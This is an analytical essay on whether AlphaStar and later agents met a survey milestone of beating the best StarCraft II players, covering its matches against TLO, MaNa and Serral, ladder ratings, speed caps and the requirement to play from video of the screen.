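The first version of AlphaStar, which played its matches in December 2018, was trained in a shorter, 14-day league and could play only Protoss against Protoss on one map, Catalyst LE. Dario "TLO" Wünsch therefore had to play a race he didn't use in tournaments. He prepared with about a hundred games and described his Protoss as "not pro level", Synced (2019) reported. His defeat shows that the program was strong, but it is weak evidence of how it would do against the best players.

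Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz was a better test, since he specialised in Protoss. In its first announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind described him as one of the ten strongest Protoss players. Korzekwa (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's World Championship Series Circuit. The circuit ran separately from the Korean one, and no player from outside Korea had been world champion until Serral won in 2018. So MaNa was an excellent professional but well short of the best in the world.

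If MaNa and AlphaStar had been equally strong, AlphaStar would have won all five games only 3% of the time. So it was probably better than MaNa at this one pairing of races, under the conditions of the match. But Korzekwa warns that this doesn't make it the stronger player in general. AlphaStar had looser speed limits than in later matches and could view the whole map at once. MaNa also had no chance to learn one opponent's habits, because DeepMind used a different agent in each game.

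When DeepMind announced these results in January 2019, MaNa played one more game live and won. This time AlphaStar could see only about one screen of the map at a time and had trained for just seven days. According to Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, MaNa won by exploiting AlphaStar's obvious failure to manage its units sensibly. Korzekwa suspects that the restricted view and short training explain the loss better than flaws that every version shared.

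The next test, in summer 2019, was much larger and had stricter conditions. AlphaStar now played all three races, with a restricted view and tighter speed limits that TLO had helped to design. It played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which pairs people with opponents of similar strength. Players could opt in to the experiment but didn't know which of their opponents was the program. The games used four maps: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy.

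The secrecy was imperfect, because some players noticed three accounts that had all played the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. DeepMind stopped that round of testing early, after 50 games, and used several accounts for the final agents, which played 30 games with each race.

The final agents reached the top league, Grandmaster, and placed above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. But that server had about 90,000 ranked players, so about 60 accounts were still ahead of the strongest agent, Protoss, which ranked above 99.93% of them. About 130 were ahead of the Terran agent and 220 ahead of the Zerg agent. These counts cover only one of the game's regional servers.

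### What a rating gap means for the win rate

Battle.net gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. Vinyals and colleagues used this approximation:

chance that A beats B ≈ Φ((A's rating − B's rating) ÷ 568)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It gives 50% for a difference of 0, 16% for −1 and 2% for −2, so a player has to match an opponent's rating to win half the time. The formula closely matched the actual results of AlphaStar and of human players rated above 6,000.

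The team calculated a rating of 6,334 for TLO from his 200 most recent games. The best players in the world would have had higher ratings, so the last column of this table assumes an opponent rated 7,000 for illustration.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Wins in 30 games | Expected win rate against TLO (6,334) | Against a player at 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 | 46% | 10% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 | 31% | 5% |
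| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 | 19% | 2% |

For Protoss against the stronger player, the calculation is (6,275 − 7,000) ÷ 568 = −1.28, and Φ(−1.28) is about 0.10.

Thirty games is a small sample, so each rating could easily be off by about 150 points. But even if the Protoss agent's true rating had been 300 points higher, it would have won only 23% of its games against a player at 7,000. On these figures, AlphaStar in the summer of 2019 was about as strong as a professional like TLO when it played Protoss, and somewhat weaker with the other races. It was well below the milestone's standard if "best" means the top of the world rankings.

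Its 25 wins in 30 games with Protoss don't contradict this. By the same formula, an agent rated 6,275 with that record faced opponents rated about 5,700 on average. It met some professionals on the server, but most of its games were against weaker players.

### The games against Serral

Joona "Serral" Sotala of Finland, the 2018 world champion, played AlphaStar at BlizzCon, a convention that the game's publisher, Blizzard, held on 1 and 2 November 2019. Any visitor could challenge the program on computers in the arcade area, according to Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*. Serral played without a warm-up or his own equipment, which matters in a game where professionals make hundreds of actions a minute.

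AlphaStar won all three of its games as Protoss, its best race. It won its one game as Zerg with an early attack that barely succeeded. It lost as Terran because it kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack, even after Serral switched to powerful late-game units that destroyed one army after another. According to one detailed account from the time, two of AlphaStar's four wins were very narrow.

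The result is hard to reconcile with the ladder ratings. If AlphaStar had a 10% chance of winning each game, it would win four or more out of five only about once in 2,000 attempts. Either this version was stronger than the one on the ladder, the conditions hurt Serral's play a lot, or his rating would have been well below 7,000. The first two are probably both true, because the account describes this version as newer and more polished, and the conditions were clearly bad for him.

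A 4–1 score alone gives only a rough idea of a win rate. A player who wins half the time in the long run gets at least four wins in five games 19% of the time, and one who wins 30% of the time does so 3% of the time. The games suggest that AlphaStar could win a third or more of its games against Serral in that setting. They don't show that it could win half of them if he had his own keyboard and time to prepare.

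Another player at the event reportedly won seven of ten games against AlphaStar, also without a warm-up or his own equipment. A spectator said he had more or less worked the program out by the end.

### Who counts as "the best human players"?

"The best players" could mean professionals in general, the few who compete for world titles, or the single best player. If it means professionals, AlphaStar met this part of the description in December 2018, at least against MaNa. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at the game so soon.

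There were hundreds of professionals and strong amateurs, but the survey asks about the best players. Other tasks in the same list use weaker standards, such as a novice or a professional game tester, so the survey's writers could have specified an easier opponent. But "players" is plural, so it would be odd to require a win over one particular champion. The most natural reading is the small group who could plausibly win a world championship, such as Serral or Park "Dark" Ryung Woo, the South Korean who won the title in 2019. AlphaStar played no public series against Dark.

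"At least 50% of the time" is also vague, because the question doesn't say how many games to count or whether the humans may study the program first. A program might win the first five games because its style is unfamiliar, then lose most of the next fifty once people had found its habits. Vinyals and colleagues say their blind games don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up in repeated play against the same people. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen and "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". MaNa also said he could still spot weaknesses in the October version.

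There is a good argument for counting a short match anyway. The 2016 survey went out about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, which AI researchers took as proof that a machine could beat the best. Respondents probably imagined something similar for StarCraft, and AlphaStar also beat Serral 4–1. But Serral played in a convention arcade, whereas Lee played a formal, prearranged match, so a judge who accepts five games as enough can still reject AlphaStar's result.

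The evidence suggests that by 2019 a machine had beaten professionals well over half the time, but its win rate against the few best players in fair conditions was unknown and probably below half.

The survey asked about feasibility. In 17 days of further training, AlphaStar moved from the top 0.5% of players on the European server to the top 0.15%. A year is about eight times as long as its whole 44-day training run, so a lab that continued training it for a year could have improved it a good deal. DeepMind chose not to because it considered its StarCraft challenge complete.

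Beating the best players was probably feasible by about 2020, setting aside the questions of speed and video, but the case is weaker than for Atari. The gap to the top was still several hundred rating points, and more training might not have removed the kind of flaw a prepared champion looks for. No earlier StarCraft program had closed a gap like this, whereas DeepMind had shown that it could handle difficult Atari games.

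### Why Levermore changed his verdict

In his February 2023 count of the survey's milestones, Patrick Levermore marked StarCraft as met. A commenter disagreed, writing that AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions, and reported seeing no progress since 2019. The commenter accepted that a year of concerted work might change this but called the idea speculative.

Levermore agreed and changed the verdict to false on 3 March. He explained that "the best human players" could mean professionals, whom AlphaStar had beaten more than half the time, or the very best player. He now preferred the second meaning. He thought AlphaStar had reached a top-20 score, though the ladder figures suggest a lower rank. He also put its win rate against Serral at two thirds and noted that Serral had been heavily restricted.

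Two thirds is more than 50%, so a stricter meaning of "best" doesn't by itself produce the new verdict. Levermore also had to discount the games with Serral because of their conditions. That seems fair, but someone who accepted his meaning of "best" and thought the conditions tolerable would have to mark the milestone as met.

Another commenter thought either verdict was reasonable. DeepMind had slowed AlphaStar down on purpose, and this commenter saw no reason why a version without a speed limit couldn't beat the best humans. In this commenter's view, the answer depends on whether the question implies a realistic speed limit and on how much a lab could do in a year.

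The change did not affect how accurate the experts looked, because they had given this milestone a 50% chance of being met within five years of the survey, and a 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.21 in the same edit because Levermore changed another milestone, about explaining how a game is played, to true.

### Later agents

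Several other groups have built agents similar to AlphaStar, often with far less computing power. SCC, from the Chinese company inspir.ai, beat professional players at a live event in 2020. DI-star is open source, so others can download and train it. ROA-Star, published in 2023, changed AlphaStar's league by giving the exploiters specific goals and teaching the agents to respond to their opponent's apparent plans. Wins over professionals confirm that AlphaStar's results were no fluke, but, like AlphaStar's defeat of MaNa, they don't settle whether a machine can beat the best players half the time.

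Agents built on language models have started at a much lower level. Researchers have mostly tested them against the game's built-in computer opponents, which are weak by professional standards. AlphaStar won 96% of its Protoss games against the built-in "elite" opponent after its imitation stage, before league training began.

No agent has beaten the current top players in a well-documented public series under normal tournament conditions. Such a series would be easy to arrange, since Serral is still among the best in the world and won the Esports World Cup in 2025. A few dozen games on his own equipment, with time to study the program's replays, would come much closer to answering the survey's question than the five games in 2019.

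## StarCraft II: how fast may the machine act?

The StarCraft question sets no limit on speed, so a program that gave ten thousand orders a minute could still satisfy it. But when DeepMind revealed AlphaStar's ten wins over TLO and MaNa in January 2019, people argued mostly about speed. Many players thought that AlphaStar had won just by clicking faster than the two professionals, and that such wins proved little.

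### Why average speed misleads

The usual measure of a StarCraft player's speed is actions per minute, or APM. It counts every command a player gives, including selecting units and pressing hotkeys, even if the command changes nothing. The game also reports effective actions per minute, which leaves out commands the game classes as redundant. Neither measures precision (how close a click lands to its target) or reaction time (the delay between an event in the game and the player's response).

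DeepMind reported in its January 2019 announcement that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won through better decisions and not through "superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface", which gave it direct access to a list of units.

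These averages are weak evidence for that conclusion, because they count useless actions along with useful ones. Korzekwa played a match against the game's built-in opponent with as much pointless clicking as he could manage, and compared it with a normal match from earlier that day. His APM was 130 with the extra clicks and 50 without, and he thought the two matches had gone about equally well. A player can also hold down a key to repeat a command, which can produce more than 100 commands a second, or 6,000 APM, with altered computer settings.

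AlphaStar also had fewer chores. With its view of the whole map, it spent no actions on looking around.

Averages also don't show when the actions happen, and the fight that decides a game may last only ten seconds. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys. It also conceded that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

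### Korzekwa's replay study

Replays of StarCraft II games record every command. In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, Korzekwa found that the program averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) to MaNa's 270, and that its fastest five seconds reached 495 APM to his 615. But MaNa's fastest seconds came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. AlphaStar's came in the fight that probably won it the game, as it moved units into MaNa's base, picked off the most vulnerable defenders and used a special ability to lift others off the ground.

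Korzekwa then tried to find out how fast people can act in a fight. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit which professionals were exceptionally fast, and collected 51 tournament replays with at least one of those players. He ended up with 15 games, because some files were too old to open, he left out others that repeated the same players, maps or pairings of races, and he stopped when he seemed to have enough data.

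A replay program showed him each player's APM in five-second windows. He noted each player's three highest peaks, then watched the game to see whether the player was mainly fighting during each one. He added two to four windows per player from fights.

Outside fights, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In fights, their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, with a few much higher. In those few cases, the players were usually also ordering new units or clicking repeatedly, and Korzekwa couldn't say with confidence that anybody had passed 400 to 450 APM with combat commands alone. One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215 APM.

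In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, its peak speed in combat was just under 500 actions per minute (APM) or higher. Korzekwa found 14 cases in which it averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of fighting, and six in which it stayed above 500 APM for more than five seconds. It made no misplaced or wasted clicks at these speeds.

He acknowledges several weaknesses in his method. His sample depended on suggestions from a few Reddit users and friends. He decided by eye who was fighting, and he isn't an expert on the game. The replay program seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which could be a serious error in five-second windows. He also calls the choice of five seconds somewhat arbitrary.

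Some of these problems make his conclusion safer. He looked for unusually fast humans, and the other commands mixed into their fights raised their numbers further, so both problems narrow the measured gap between people and AlphaStar. A bigger limitation is that the AlphaStar data come from five games against one player on one map.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar was fast enough for its speed to have substantially influenced the result, and that it probably won because of speed. He thought the second claim was harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics did. That seems right, since a program can be both faster than its opponent and better at making decisions, and we can't tell from the replays how AlphaStar would have done at MaNa's speed.

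### How a cap can still allow a decisive burst

DeepMind capped AlphaStar's speed in these matches. Oriol Vinyals, who led the team with David Silver, listed the caps the day after the broadcast. The last column converts each cap into a number of actions.

| Window | Highest average APM | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
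| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The system ignored any actions over these caps, and Vinyals said the team had taken the values from human statistics.

Suppose a minute of play includes one ten-second fight. A professional gives 250 commands in that minute, 50 of them during the fight (a rate of 300 APM). A program gives 100 commands during the fight, none in the five seconds before and after it, and one a second for the remaining 40 seconds. This breaks none of the four caps. The program averages 140 APM over the minute and the professional 250, yet the program gives twice as many commands in the fight. If some of the professional's 50 are repeated clicks, the program's real advantage is larger.

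A cap also does not limit how a program spreads its actions within the shortest window. StarCraft II advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds. A program that acted at every step, at more than 1,300 APM, could use its whole five-second allowance in a little over two seconds and then wait.

The main problem was that the limits were based on human play. Professionals do reach 600 APM, but Korzekwa found that they do so mostly between fights, by tapping hotkeys or holding down a key. A program with the same allowance can use all of it on precise attacks.

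### The tighter limits of 2019

For the version that played on the European server, DeepMind reduced the allowance from 50 actions in five seconds to 22, not counting duplicates. Vinyals and colleagues also describe two delays. About 110 milliseconds passed between AlphaStar receiving an image of the game state and its action taking effect. The program also chose in advance when to observe the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later and sometimes several seconds later, so it could be late to notice an unexpected attack.

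Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 a minute, but the game's APM counter can show a much higher number. One AlphaStar action includes the choice of units, the command and the target, which usually take a person several inputs. The team reported effective actions per minute as the game measured them. The peak in this table is the level that a player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar's average | Humans' average | AlphaStar's peak | Humans' peak |
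|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

Vinyals and colleagues stress that AlphaStar's peaks were well below those of humans. But the human peaks evidently still include held-down keys, the same flaw as in the January comparison. The highest human figure for Zerg was 4,166 actions a minute, which nobody reaches with separate, aimed clicks. The table also doesn't separate fights from the rest of the game.

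Korzekwa's evidence on this version is more reassuring. In some replays from players who believed they had met AlphaStar on the server, he found that its speed peaked at about 380 APM, outside combat. He hadn't analysed these games as carefully as the earlier ones, and the published figures show that AlphaStar occasionally went faster. DeepMind released all the replays, so anyone could check by applying his method to them.

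DeepMind set the limits in consultation with professional players and Blizzard employees. The professional player TLO formally approved them, and wrote that AlphaStar had excellent and precise control but didn't feel superhuman. He is one of the paper's authors, so his approval isn't independent, but he had lost to the faster version and was in a good position to notice the difference. The paper concedes that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers.

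To see how much the limit mattered, the team also trained separate agents under different limits and rated them against a fixed set of test agents. They used the same simplified test that had shown the value of the human games and the exploiters.

| Speed limit, compared with the standard one | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

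Halving the limit on actions made almost no difference, while cutting it to a tenth made the agents much weaker. Surprisingly, agents with a looser limit, or none, also did worse than those with the standard limit. The standard agent's 148-point lead over the agent with no limit corresponds to winning about six games in ten. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have refined small manoeuvres instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

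This is good evidence that the 2019 version wasn't strong because of its speed, at least against other programs. It is much weaker evidence about games against people, because the test agents were versions of AlphaStar, which don't get tired or lose track of a fight. Humans may suffer far more from fast opponents than those agents did.

### The case for an implied speed limit

Anyone who wants to reject a fast win has to read a condition into the question. The argument for doing so runs like this:

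1. The authors of the survey chose StarCraft because it tests planning.
2. Computers have long been faster than people, so winning through speed is uninteresting and shows nothing about planning.
3. A win through speed is therefore not the event that the question is about.

The first premise is partly true. The question lists four features of StarCraft, and two of them, hidden enemies and long-term plans, fit the premise well. But a third is that the game runs in continuous time, so acting under time pressure was part of the intended difficulty.

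The second premise has more support. Blizzard designed the game for people with ordinary hands and eyes, and Vinyals and colleagues argue that removing those human limits changes the nature of the game. Players gave an example from the matches with MaNa. An army of Stalkers, which can teleport a short distance, should lose to an army of Immortals, which are slower and tougher. AlphaStar's Stalkers won because it could pull back each damaged one just in time. A human who chose the same army without that level of control would have lost. Korzekwa agrees that we should care less about machines that win by being faster than about machines that make better decisions.

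The most successful StarCraft programs before AlphaStar took tens of thousands of actions a minute, yet according to Vinyals and colleagues none had beaten a professional or even a strong amateur. AlphaStar must have been doing something well besides acting quickly, so even a win that relied partly on speed is informative.

The argument is weakest in the step from its first two premises to its conclusion. A forecasting question describes an event, and the reason people find that event interesting is not one of its conditions. The same survey sets explicit handicaps in other questions, such as 20 minutes of practice for Atari and a human number of games for Go, and the StarCraft question itself limits the machine to video of the screen. Whoever wrote these conditions could have added a speed limit if they had wanted one.

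In 2019 Korzekwa asked friends, colleagues and others when an agent would be clearly better than the best humans. He specified "human-level apm and reaction speed" and input from screen pixels. The median of the 20 useful responses was two years.

Defenders of the intended reading can reasonably reply that the missing clause may be an oversight, because the fast programs of 2016 were so bad that the authors had little reason to worry about a machine winning on speed. That makes it hard to infer what the authors wanted, but the question respondents saw still had no speed limit, and each respondent may have imagined something different.

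### Is speed the skill?

A former semi-professional player who had consistently ranked as a Grandmaster disputed the second premise in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. In this player's view, being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very quickly. A beginner needs seconds to decide on a move that a professional, after years of practice, finds in milliseconds. People can physically click fast enough to control units one by one, as MaNa's bursts between fights show, but they can't decide that fast in a real game. The player compared AlphaStar to a chess program playing speed chess, whose wins nobody would attribute to moving the pieces faster.

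If this is right, a speed limit handicaps the machine in the skill that separates professionals from amateurs, and a fast win is a proper win. The argument is a good reply to the idea that speed is mere athletics. But Korzekwa's data don't settle whether professionals are limited by their hands or their decisions. The professionals' fastest bursts came from easy actions, such as tapping the same few keys, and they were slower in fights. They may have slowed down because deciding was hard, or because moving the mouse accurately across the screen was hard. One test would be to have professionals rehearse a single fight until they knew every move in advance. If their combat speed then rose towards 600 APM, the semi-professional would have a strong case.

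Precision is the harder problem for this view. *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* (Madan, 2020) argues that people can't attend to the whole screen at once and have less control than a program over exactly where and when they act. A program with the same spread of APM as a human would still waste far fewer of its actions. The paper also cites research finding that expert players' performance can start to decline at age 24, which would be odd if the skill were only knowledge. The semi-professional expected a machine with a mouse, a keyboard and human motor control to make largely the same "inhuman" plays, but nobody has built one to test this.

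The semi-professional also agreed that AlphaStar's matches weren't fair. But the semi-professional complained that no measure of fairness would end the argument, because after agreeing on APM, people could object to perfect clicking, and then to a program that sees the whole screen at once.

### Has an uncapped agent beaten the best players?

DeepMind's 2018 version had loose speed limits and played professionals below the very top. Its later public results came under tighter limits. Programs without any speed limit have mostly played each other, and still do in some recent contests. *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, October 2026) reports on one in which AI-written programs for the original StarCraft played human-written ones.

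A commenter on Levermore's count saw no reason why an uncapped AlphaStar couldn't beat the best humans. This is a claim about feasibility, and it has some support. AlphaStar had a speed advantage over MaNa even under its caps, and people have trouble defending against attacks in several places at once. DeepMind's internal estimate rated the agents that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000, well above the rating the slower version later earned on the server. But that estimate came from games between programs, and the agent that lost to MaNa in January had a rating above 7,000 on the same leaderboard.

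Simply removing the cap may help less than expected. In the experiment with different limits, an agent trained without a cap was weaker than one trained with a cap. A lab could probably avoid this by training under a cap first and relaxing it later, or by training for longer, though DeepMind published no test of either. An uncapped agent might also keep flaws like the one MaNa exploited in the live game.

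Read literally, the StarCraft milestone sets no speed limit, which makes it more likely that a lab could have met it by about 2020. Adding a human speed limit weakens the case, but perhaps only slightly, since in DeepMind's test an agent allowed half the standard number of actions did almost as well as one allowed all of them. People who disagree about speed may therefore disagree less than they expect about whether the milestone was met. With or without a limit, the win rate against the top few players is the bigger uncertainty.

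### Later attempts at a fair limit

After the 2018 matches, players and researchers proposed several ways to limit a program beyond capping its APM. One was to make its clicks miss at random, with larger errors when it clicked in quick succession, as happens to people. Another was to delay every action by 400 or 500 milliseconds, which would make fast manoeuvres far less useful without counting actions.

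Korzekwa's study points to a simpler option, which is to cap the machine at around 215 APM. Professionals can win tournament games with a combat peak at that level, so the cap would be hard to call unfair to the human. A judge also wouldn't have to work out exactly what human speed is. Some observers in the StarCraft community had said they would be impressed only if a machine won while acting more slowly than a human. If the machine lost, though, it might still have been able to win at a speed closer to a professional's.

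Madan doubted that any such adjustment would make skilled humans a suitable benchmark for real-time play, and suggested studying programs' decision-making strategies instead. That may be sensible for research, but it doesn't help resolve a question about who wins.

The most prominent recent attempt to hold a program to human limits concerned another game, League of Legends, in which two teams of five compete and each player mainly controls one character. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk challenged the game's best team to play Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI, in 2026. His post, quoted by miscellaneousstuff (2025) in *TLoL*, set two conditions. The program could see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and its reaction time and click rate had to be "no faster than human".

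Musk did write down a speed condition for Grok 5's League of Legends challenge, that it be no faster than a human, but the condition is ambiguous. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) took it to mean average human ability, though a professional clicks much faster than an average person. Musk also did not specify a time window or any limit on precision. DeepMind could have described its 2018 caps as no faster than human too, since it took them from human statistics. The ambiguity would matter less in League of Legends than in StarCraft, because a player with one character has fewer chances to benefit from a burst of commands than a player with an army.

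T1, a South Korean team with six world championships, accepted the challenge, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok*. Outlook Respawn reported that xAI had delayed Grok 5 until early 2026. In September 2026 the xAI model in the news was still Grok 4.7 (Allan, 2026, *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)*). By early December no report of a match with T1 seems to have appeared.

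## StarCraft II: what counts as playing from a video of the screen?

The StarCraft milestone requires a machine to beat the best players when "given a video of the screen". No version of AlphaStar played that way. In all its matches against people, it received the game state as data, mainly a list of units and their properties. Someone who reads the wording literally can therefore mark the milestone as not done without deciding who the best players are or how fast a machine may act.

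In September 2019, after AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa, Korzekwa wrote that the forecast had not yet resolved because the survey had specified an agent that receives only a video. He also had the impression, from people who knew more about machine learning than he did, that playing from video was not out of reach. That impression matters as much as his first point because the milestone is about what a lab could do.

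### Four ways to show a program the game

A person playing StarCraft II has to recognise small figures on a crowded screen, move the view around the map and select units before giving them orders. People also click on the wrong thing. The input researchers chose for their programs has removed some or all of this work.

| Input | Recognises units in a picture | Moves the view | Selects units as a player does | Can misclick |
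|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw interface | No | No | No | No |
| Camera interface | No | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Simplified map layers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a coarse grid |
| Screen pixels with mouse and keyboard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agents that beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018 used the raw interface. They received the exact position and health of every unit that a player could have seen by looking around the whole map. They gave orders by naming units and coordinates. Korzekwa points out that they therefore didn't need to aim a mouse and couldn't hit the wrong key. Vinyals said DeepMind had relaxed the limits on what the agents could see mostly to save computing power. A game takes about 1,000 moves without camera movements, and two or three times as many with them.

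On the screen, a cloaked unit is a faint shimmer that people often miss. DeepMind at first left the shimmer out of AlphaStar's input, then added a signal that switches on at any position with a cloaked unit, so the program didn't have to spot the shimmer itself.

With the camera interface, the program has to use actions to move its view. In the version that played on the European server, the view was a rectangle of 32 by 20 units of map distance. The program received little more than the owner and position of enemies outside this view, which is roughly what a person gets from the overview map in the corner of the screen. But the input was still a list of up to 512 units and other objects. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this input included things a person must infer or remember, such as an enemy's armour upgrades, the time until its next attack, and units hidden behind others.

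This version could also select any group of its own units, wherever they were. Vinyals and colleagues write that it didn't seem to exploit this ability, because it had learned from human games. That is hard to reconcile with the replays Korzekwa watched from players who thought they had played AlphaStar. Their opponent didn't use control groups, the hotkeys people use to select distant units, and he knew of no strong player who plays without them.

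Map layers are simplified pictures, each a small grid in which every cell holds one fact, such as who owns the unit there or how high the ground is. The program has to work out where things are, but it doesn't have to recognise a unit by its shape. DeepMind's first StarCraft II agents, in 2017, used layers for both the screen and the overview map, and made little progress in full games. AlphaStar kept the layers for the overview map but replaced the screen layers with a list of units. Vinyals described the list as much the same information in a different arrangement. That is a fair defence of the change, but neither format requires the program to recognise units in an ordinary picture.

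The survey question restricts what the machine sees but doesn't mention how it gives orders, so a program that watched a video and sent its commands straight to the game would satisfy the wording. The benchmark *GameWorld* (2026), by contrast, tests models that act through mouse and keyboard, the interface its designers consider closest to a human player's. When asked in January 2019, Vinyals said DeepMind had no plans at the time to train an agent on pixels with physical mouse and keyboard actions.

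### What the camera cost AlphaStar

MaNa's one win came against the agent that had to move a camera. That agent had trained for seven days, half as long as the league that produced the agents he lost to, so we can't tell from the result how much the camera mattered. It was also a single game, and even an agent that beats MaNa four times in five would sometimes lose to him.

Korzekwa blamed both and gave a reason for each. The camera agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its army, perhaps because it had to remember what it could no longer see. On training, he noted that the agents that played TLO had practised for about as long as the camera agent, and they lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa.

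The comparison with TLO's opponents probably underrates the camera agent. DeepMind trained it against the existing league, so it had strong opponents from the start. Its estimated rating passed 7,000, while the agents that beat TLO were at about 5,500. DeepMind also trained a new agent with the raw interface for the same seven days, and the camera agent ended up almost level with it. This is a much better test of the camera's effect than the loss to MaNa, and it suggests that the camera weakened play only slightly. However, both ratings came from games against other programs, and Korzekwa couldn't tell whether any of those programs had learned the kind of harassment MaNa used.

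Vinyals and colleagues later measured the camera's effect at an early stage of training. Agents that had only imitated human games beat the built-in "elite" opponent 96% of the time without a camera and 87% of the time with one, so the camera roughly tripled their losses. The opponent was weak, and the agents hadn't yet trained in a league. The January comparison suggests that league training removes most of the gap.

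The version in the *Nature* paper, which played on the European server, reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, using a camera. We can't tell from this how much stronger it would have been without one, especially as DeepMind tightened the speed limits at the same time. TLO did notice an effect, writing that when he did several things at once, AlphaStar "doesn't always catch everything at the same time".

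The *Nature* version of AlphaStar fails the video condition, as the 2018 version did, because the program still receives a list of details and not a picture. In October 2019 DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar now had the same kind of constraints as people, "including viewing the world through a camera", but the camera only decides which details appear in the list.

### What the program may learn from

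"Given a video of the screen" might restrict only what the program sees during a match, or also what it trains on. Levermore thought a program could train on more than the video as long as it used nothing else while playing.

The question's wording supports him. It requires the machine to use video of the screen when it beats the best players, but sets no limit on training.

This matters because some of the best training methods use information that no player has. While AlphaStar was learning, one part of the system estimated AlphaStar's chance of winning from what both players could see. DeepMind didn't need that part during matches. Agents trained with the opponent's information won 82% of their games against a fixed set of opponents, and agents trained without it won 22%. A lab aiming for the milestone could go further and train one program on the full unit list, then train a second program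 that sees only the screen to copy the first one's choices. The second program would still be playing from a video.

### Could a lab just add an image recogniser?

One commenter on Levermore's count saw no reason why a lab couldn't train an image classifier to turn screen pixels into AlphaStar's inputs. If this is right, the video condition required only some extra engineering, and someone judging what was feasible can almost ignore it.

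Much of this is plausible. The game always draws a given kind of unit from the same model, and it can supply an image with a list of what the image contains, so a lab could produce as many labelled examples as it wanted. In *AVA*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) released a StarCraft II test environment that provides both the image and the list. There was also a precedent in another fast game, as DeepMind's agents had reached human level from pixels by 2019 in one of the team modes of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter.

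But a recogniser can't recover AlphaStar's full input, because some of it isn't on the screen. Even with the camera, AlphaStar received a list of its own units across the whole map. A program watching a video would have to look at each group of units to check on it, and would have to remember or estimate the enemy's upgrades and the time until each unit's next attack. The recogniser would produce a shorter list with gaps. AlphaStar had never learned to play from such a list, so the lab would have to train it again.

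The recogniser would also make mistakes, probably most often in big fights, where dozens of units overlap. AlphaStar gained a lot from precise control in those fights. A lab could prepare the program for these mistakes by deleting and corrupting entries in the list during training. Training on the list would also avoid drawing every frame of the training matches, which matters because DeepMind ran 192,000 matches at a time, 16,000 for each of its 12 agents. The lab would then need real pictures only to train the recogniser and to play the actual matches.

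The extra delay is a smaller worry because a fast recogniser would add tens of milliseconds to AlphaStar's roughly 110, keeping it well within human reaction times.

Each of these problems has a plausible solution, and a well-staffed lab could probably have worked through them in a year. But a program playing from video would almost certainly be somewhat weaker than one with the list, and AlphaStar had no margin over the best players. The lab would have had to make up the lost strength in the same year that it added video. The commenter's argument is good evidence that a program could have played very well from video by about 2020, but weaker evidence that it could have won half its games against world champions.

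### Programs that play from the screen today

No published program seems to play full games of StarCraft II from the screen at close to a professional level. Ma and colleagues tested AI systems on 21 shorter scenarios that cover skills such as controlling units in a fight. Agents trained by reinforcement learning won at most 19.3% of the time after 5 million steps. Vision-language models, general AI models that accept pictures as well as text, won 75–90% of the time without any training on the task.

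Neither figure is much evidence about whether the milestone has been met. The environment also offers written descriptions and structured data, so an agent that wins in it may not have played from pixels. And 5 million steps is very little training, since even DeepMind's simplified experiments ran for up to 10 billion.

General models also have trouble keeping up with the game. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games for language models, pauses StarCraft II while the model thinks. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three models on League of Legends without pausing. The models received screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard in 36 tasks, such as buying a certain item within seven minutes. Most tasks had no enemy champions (the characters that players control), and the rest had computer-controlled ones at beginner difficulty.

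The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed nine of the 36 tasks. In 324 runs, no model killed an enemy champion, or helped an ally kill one, when a task required it. Two people who had each played more than 200 matches completed every task.

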